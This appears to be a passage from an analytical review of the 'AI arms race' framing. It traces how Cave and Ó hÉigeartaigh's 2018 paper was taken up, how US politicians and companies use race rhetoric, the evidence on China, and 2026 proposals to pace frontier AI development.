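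This supports restraint less than it seems to, because with these payoffs a country still never does worse by racing. Racing earns it the same as holding back if its rival holds back, and 1 point instead of 0 if its rival races. A cautious government that was unsure about its rival would therefore still race. The argument also needs a country's restraint to make its rival less likely to race, and cooperation or deterrence to be able to deal with a rival that does. The first of these is the same claim about how governments react, which lacks good evidence in the case of race talk.

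Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that there is a race. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but see it as much like a lead in any other competitive industry, where governments still weigh the benefits of speed against the harm. Their argument is weakest if AI can rapidly improve itself, since a small lead could then grow very fast. They doubt it would grow that fast, because progress would still depend on hardware and electricity, but Aschenbrenner expects it to.

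Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do, so companies and governments can be hurrying to build AI without being in a race. If chess champions play chess in a room where all the prizes are for checkers, they are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament. Similarly, people can rush to build AI when going fast is a bad strategy even for a selfish player. Grace compares them to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

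The distinction matters because people often cite "the other side is racing" as a reason to accept great risks and give up on coordination. Grace argues that this is a good reason only if the incentives really reward speed.

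## What influence has the paper had, and how is AI competition described now?

Many scholars who cite Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh use the paper to support a claim others had already made, that an AI race is dangerous. Fewer discuss its newer point that talk of a race has dangers of its own.

### What other scholars took from the paper

Hagendorff did take up that point in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, where he warns that race rhetoric makes ethical considerations look like "impediments" that researchers should get rid of. Few guideline writers shared this concern in 2019. Of the 21 documents he compared, 17 covered privacy, but fewer than half dealt with arms races or military uses of AI.

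His review also describes an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to ethical dilemmas from their line of work. Those who had seen their profession's code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from those who had not. A code of ethics is different from a story about a race, and ministers may be more easily influenced than programmers. But the experiment gives little reason to think that a better description of AI would, on its own, make developers more careful.

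In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, a 2019 research agenda, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts focused more on the race itself. They cite the paper three times: to support the claim that there is a competition to build powerful AI, to support the claim that neglecting safety in it is dangerous, and as one of several contributions to a debate that lacked rigorous modelling. The lack of modelling is a fair criticism of a five-page paper. Han and colleagues proposed to simulate teams that choose in each round between an unsafe option and a safe one that costs more and slows them down, to find out which rewards and punishments would keep teams safe. For example, other teams might refuse to share knowledge with a reckless team, or damage its reputation so that it could not recruit. Fernández Domingos and Han's 2026 experiment used the same basic choice.

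Rhetoric has little place in this agenda. Han and colleagues discuss teams' beliefs, but mainly those about how likely a disaster is and how soon AGI will arrive, not whether rivals are racing. They also use race framing, writing that media attention and political ambitions indicate that a "bidding war" has begun.

Critics of the military and nationalist uses of AI have also drawn on the paper. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, list it among critiques that they say overlooked the supposed race's effect on safety engineering. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later developed a way to decide how much risk from nuclear power a society should accept. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should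 estimate the risks and let others decide which to accept. Starr worked during a real arms race, and Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now use a doubtful one to justify setting aside standards like his.

Khlaaf and West partly blame people who warn that AI might threaten humanity's existence. They argue that such speculative dangers have helped technologists replace strict engineering standards with vague ones of their own. The charge is awkward for Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was running a centre for the study of existential risk when he co-wrote the paper they cite.

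McInerney's 2024 article *Yellow Techno-Peril* makes the broader complaint that existing critiques of the arms race narrative engage "only sparingly" with its racial side. McInerney argues that the narrative relies on the myth of a clash between Western and Eastern civilisations and revives old European and American fears of being overrun or controlled by China. If so, dropping the word "race" would not be enough, because someone who sees China as a natural enemy will also distrust a joint project with it. Critics can easily overlook this. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 slides, for example, open with quotations from Putin and the Chinese plan but none from the United States, where most of the leading companies were.

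By 2025 the paper had become a background reference. *Against racing to AGI* cites it with a "see also". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri lists six works that challenge the arms race narrative. The list includes a 2025 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh but not the 2018 paper.

### From a dangerous story to a false one

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 slides list "Rhetoric" first among the things people could work on immediately. Ideally, he suggested, AGI would be a cooperative global venture, and all stakeholders would be convinced that its benefits would reach the whole world. He proposed working out models for a joint development project and for an agreement to share the benefits, both of which would require treaties and money as well as new language. On his last slide, he still asked what the alternatives to an arms race framing might be, although he and Cave had suggested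 some a year earlier.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's May 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, became a chapter in a 2026 book on AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and his co-authors quote its conclusion, where Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case, pointing out that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. The actual race to AGI, according to the passage, is mostly between American companies.

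Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race is a fiction is bolder than the position he and Cave took in 2018, because it requires evidence about what China is doing. Their 2018 argument did not depend on whether anyone was racing.

Transformer sets out some of that evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, focuses on getting industries to use AI and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Its main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese company Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

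The evidence on whether China is racing towards AGI is mixed. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" towards it. Chinese companies may also be spending less because they have less money and cannot buy the best chips, rather than because they are not trying to win. There is good evidence that the Chinese government had not begun a public sprint towards AGI by the spring of 2026. The evidence is much weaker on what the government might be doing in secret, and Rendall and his co-authors say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

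### The race in American politics

American politicians have taken up the language that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned against. In May 2025 the Senate's commerce committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The same month, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Abiri reports that supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the arms race to China, but the ban never became law. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", which opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. By September 2026 President Trump had declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and his co-authors.

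Companies had been using the argument for years. Transformer traces it back to 2018, when Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused data about the site's users. He told senators that America would fall behind China if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later OpenAI sent the government its suggestions for the Action Plan. The document mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on material used to train AI.

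Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." She seems to be right, because people who all say they want America to win the AI race have used it to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China to stay ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip sales.

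This complicates the argument about rhetoric. If the same story can support both selling chips and withholding them, it can't be the only thing that determines policy, and some people probably choose their policy first and then cite China to justify it. But anyone who accepts the story will still find it hard to argue for developing AI more slowly. Transformer's account has limits. It relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work and, as it acknowledges, its main funder also supported two of the research organisations that helped to shape Biden's policy.

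The article also contains a rare report of race talk affecting the other side. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would have predicted. But it is one remark from one meeting, reported second-hand, and a Chinese participant had a strong incentive to blame Washington.

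Abiri answers the politicians by accepting that countries are competing for security, rather than objecting to the word "race", and asks whether giving up regulation helps them to win. He calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that a faster country is a safer one. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. He disputes the second by citing companies that say well-designed rules made their work easier. He answers the third by arguing that deregulation would leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

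The advantage of Abiri's approach is that officials can agree with it while still thinking about competition with China. Its disadvantage, like that of every appeal to people who want to win, is that it depends on safety being compatible with winning. If a study showed that a safety rule had made the United States lose its lead, Abiri's first two objections would become arguments for scrapping the rule.

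### Cambridge tries again

Eight years after the paper, another group at Cambridge criticised the race framing in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by academics, a former Japanese foreign minister, a member of the House of Lords and two of the organisers of the 2025 AI summit in Paris. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's announcement of the collection (2026), the contributors think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued something very similar, but the contributors may not have got the idea from them, since people have worried about self-fulfilling arms races for much longer than they have worried about AI.

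Verity Harding, who led the project and was once head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, accepts that countries will compete but objects to the idea of a finish line. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she writes that when nobody can tell where a race ends, the competitors are left with a single rule, which is to keep up their speed and do nothing to make a rival faster. She would rather compare AI with the space race, in which rivals agreed on rules that benefited everyone. This choice may be shrewd, because politicians who like winning can accept it. It is still an odd one, since it replaces one race with another and the space race did have a finish line, on the Moon.

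The essays discuss a group of countries that the 2018 abstract does not mention. The economist Diane Coyle argues that the arms race metaphor harms "middle powers", such as Britain, by making their interest in AI look like a choice between two sides. The historian Lawrence Freedman shows that domestic pressures can keep states in a competition as much as any real threat from abroad. Kono Taro, Japan's former foreign minister, uses his country's experience to warn that countries lose influence if they become complacent about new technology. His warning is slightly at odds with the other arguments, because it might well lead a government to hurry.

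A week later, the project's research lead, Turobov (2026), reported in *Beyond the AI arms race* on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents, covering ten years, from international bodies. He counts nine bodies but names eight: the United Nations, the OECD, the World Trade Organisation, NATO, the African Union, the G20, and the regional groups APEC and ASEAN. The researchers found that these bodies had arrived at similar priorities, such as holding people to account for what algorithms decide, protecting data, and preparing workers for change, although they had expected the contest between the United States and China to have divided the bodies.

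The bodies differ on methods. On transparency, for example, APEC wants officials to approve the use of AI in advance and keep the final say, while ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI has affected a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 asks only for shared principles. Turobov regards these as different ways of letting people examine and challenge a decision. He concludes that countries can cooperate without first agreeing on identical rules.

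The finding usefully corrects the picture of a world with only two players, but it is weak evidence about whether those two are racing. Almost any government will endorse accountability and data protection, and none of the eight bodies builds the most powerful AI systems. Counting four different mechanisms as one also makes agreement easier to find. The United States and China, which belong to several of these bodies, could sign all of these documents and still cut corners to beat each other.

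### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. Like "race," "pace" is a running term, but it doesn't necessarily imply a competitor.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk backed the call, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). But in a 2024 essay, according to Transformer, Amodei had proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals, who could share in the benefits if they became democracies.

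In November Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws requiring the leading laboratories to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. Under the plan, the government could block dangerous training, and a laboratory would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

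His rivals may support him because they welcome a rule that slows them all, or because they have noticed that they are ahead and that expensive rules would keep newcomers out. David Sacks takes the second view. Axios reports that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has bent the rules to its own advantage. His side says that companies talk about danger to get the regulation they want, whereas Transformer says that they talk about a race to avoid regulation. Both could be true of the same company in different years, and neither accusation settles whether a 90-day wait would make anyone safer.

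The other reply is that China will not wait. Rendall and his co-authors note that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Some of their examples come from the arguments over a slowdown in September. An agreement with China would be the most direct answer. In May 2026, Transformer relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the US and Chinese governments were "weighing the launch of official discussions" about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the US side. Around the same time, he wrote online that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.
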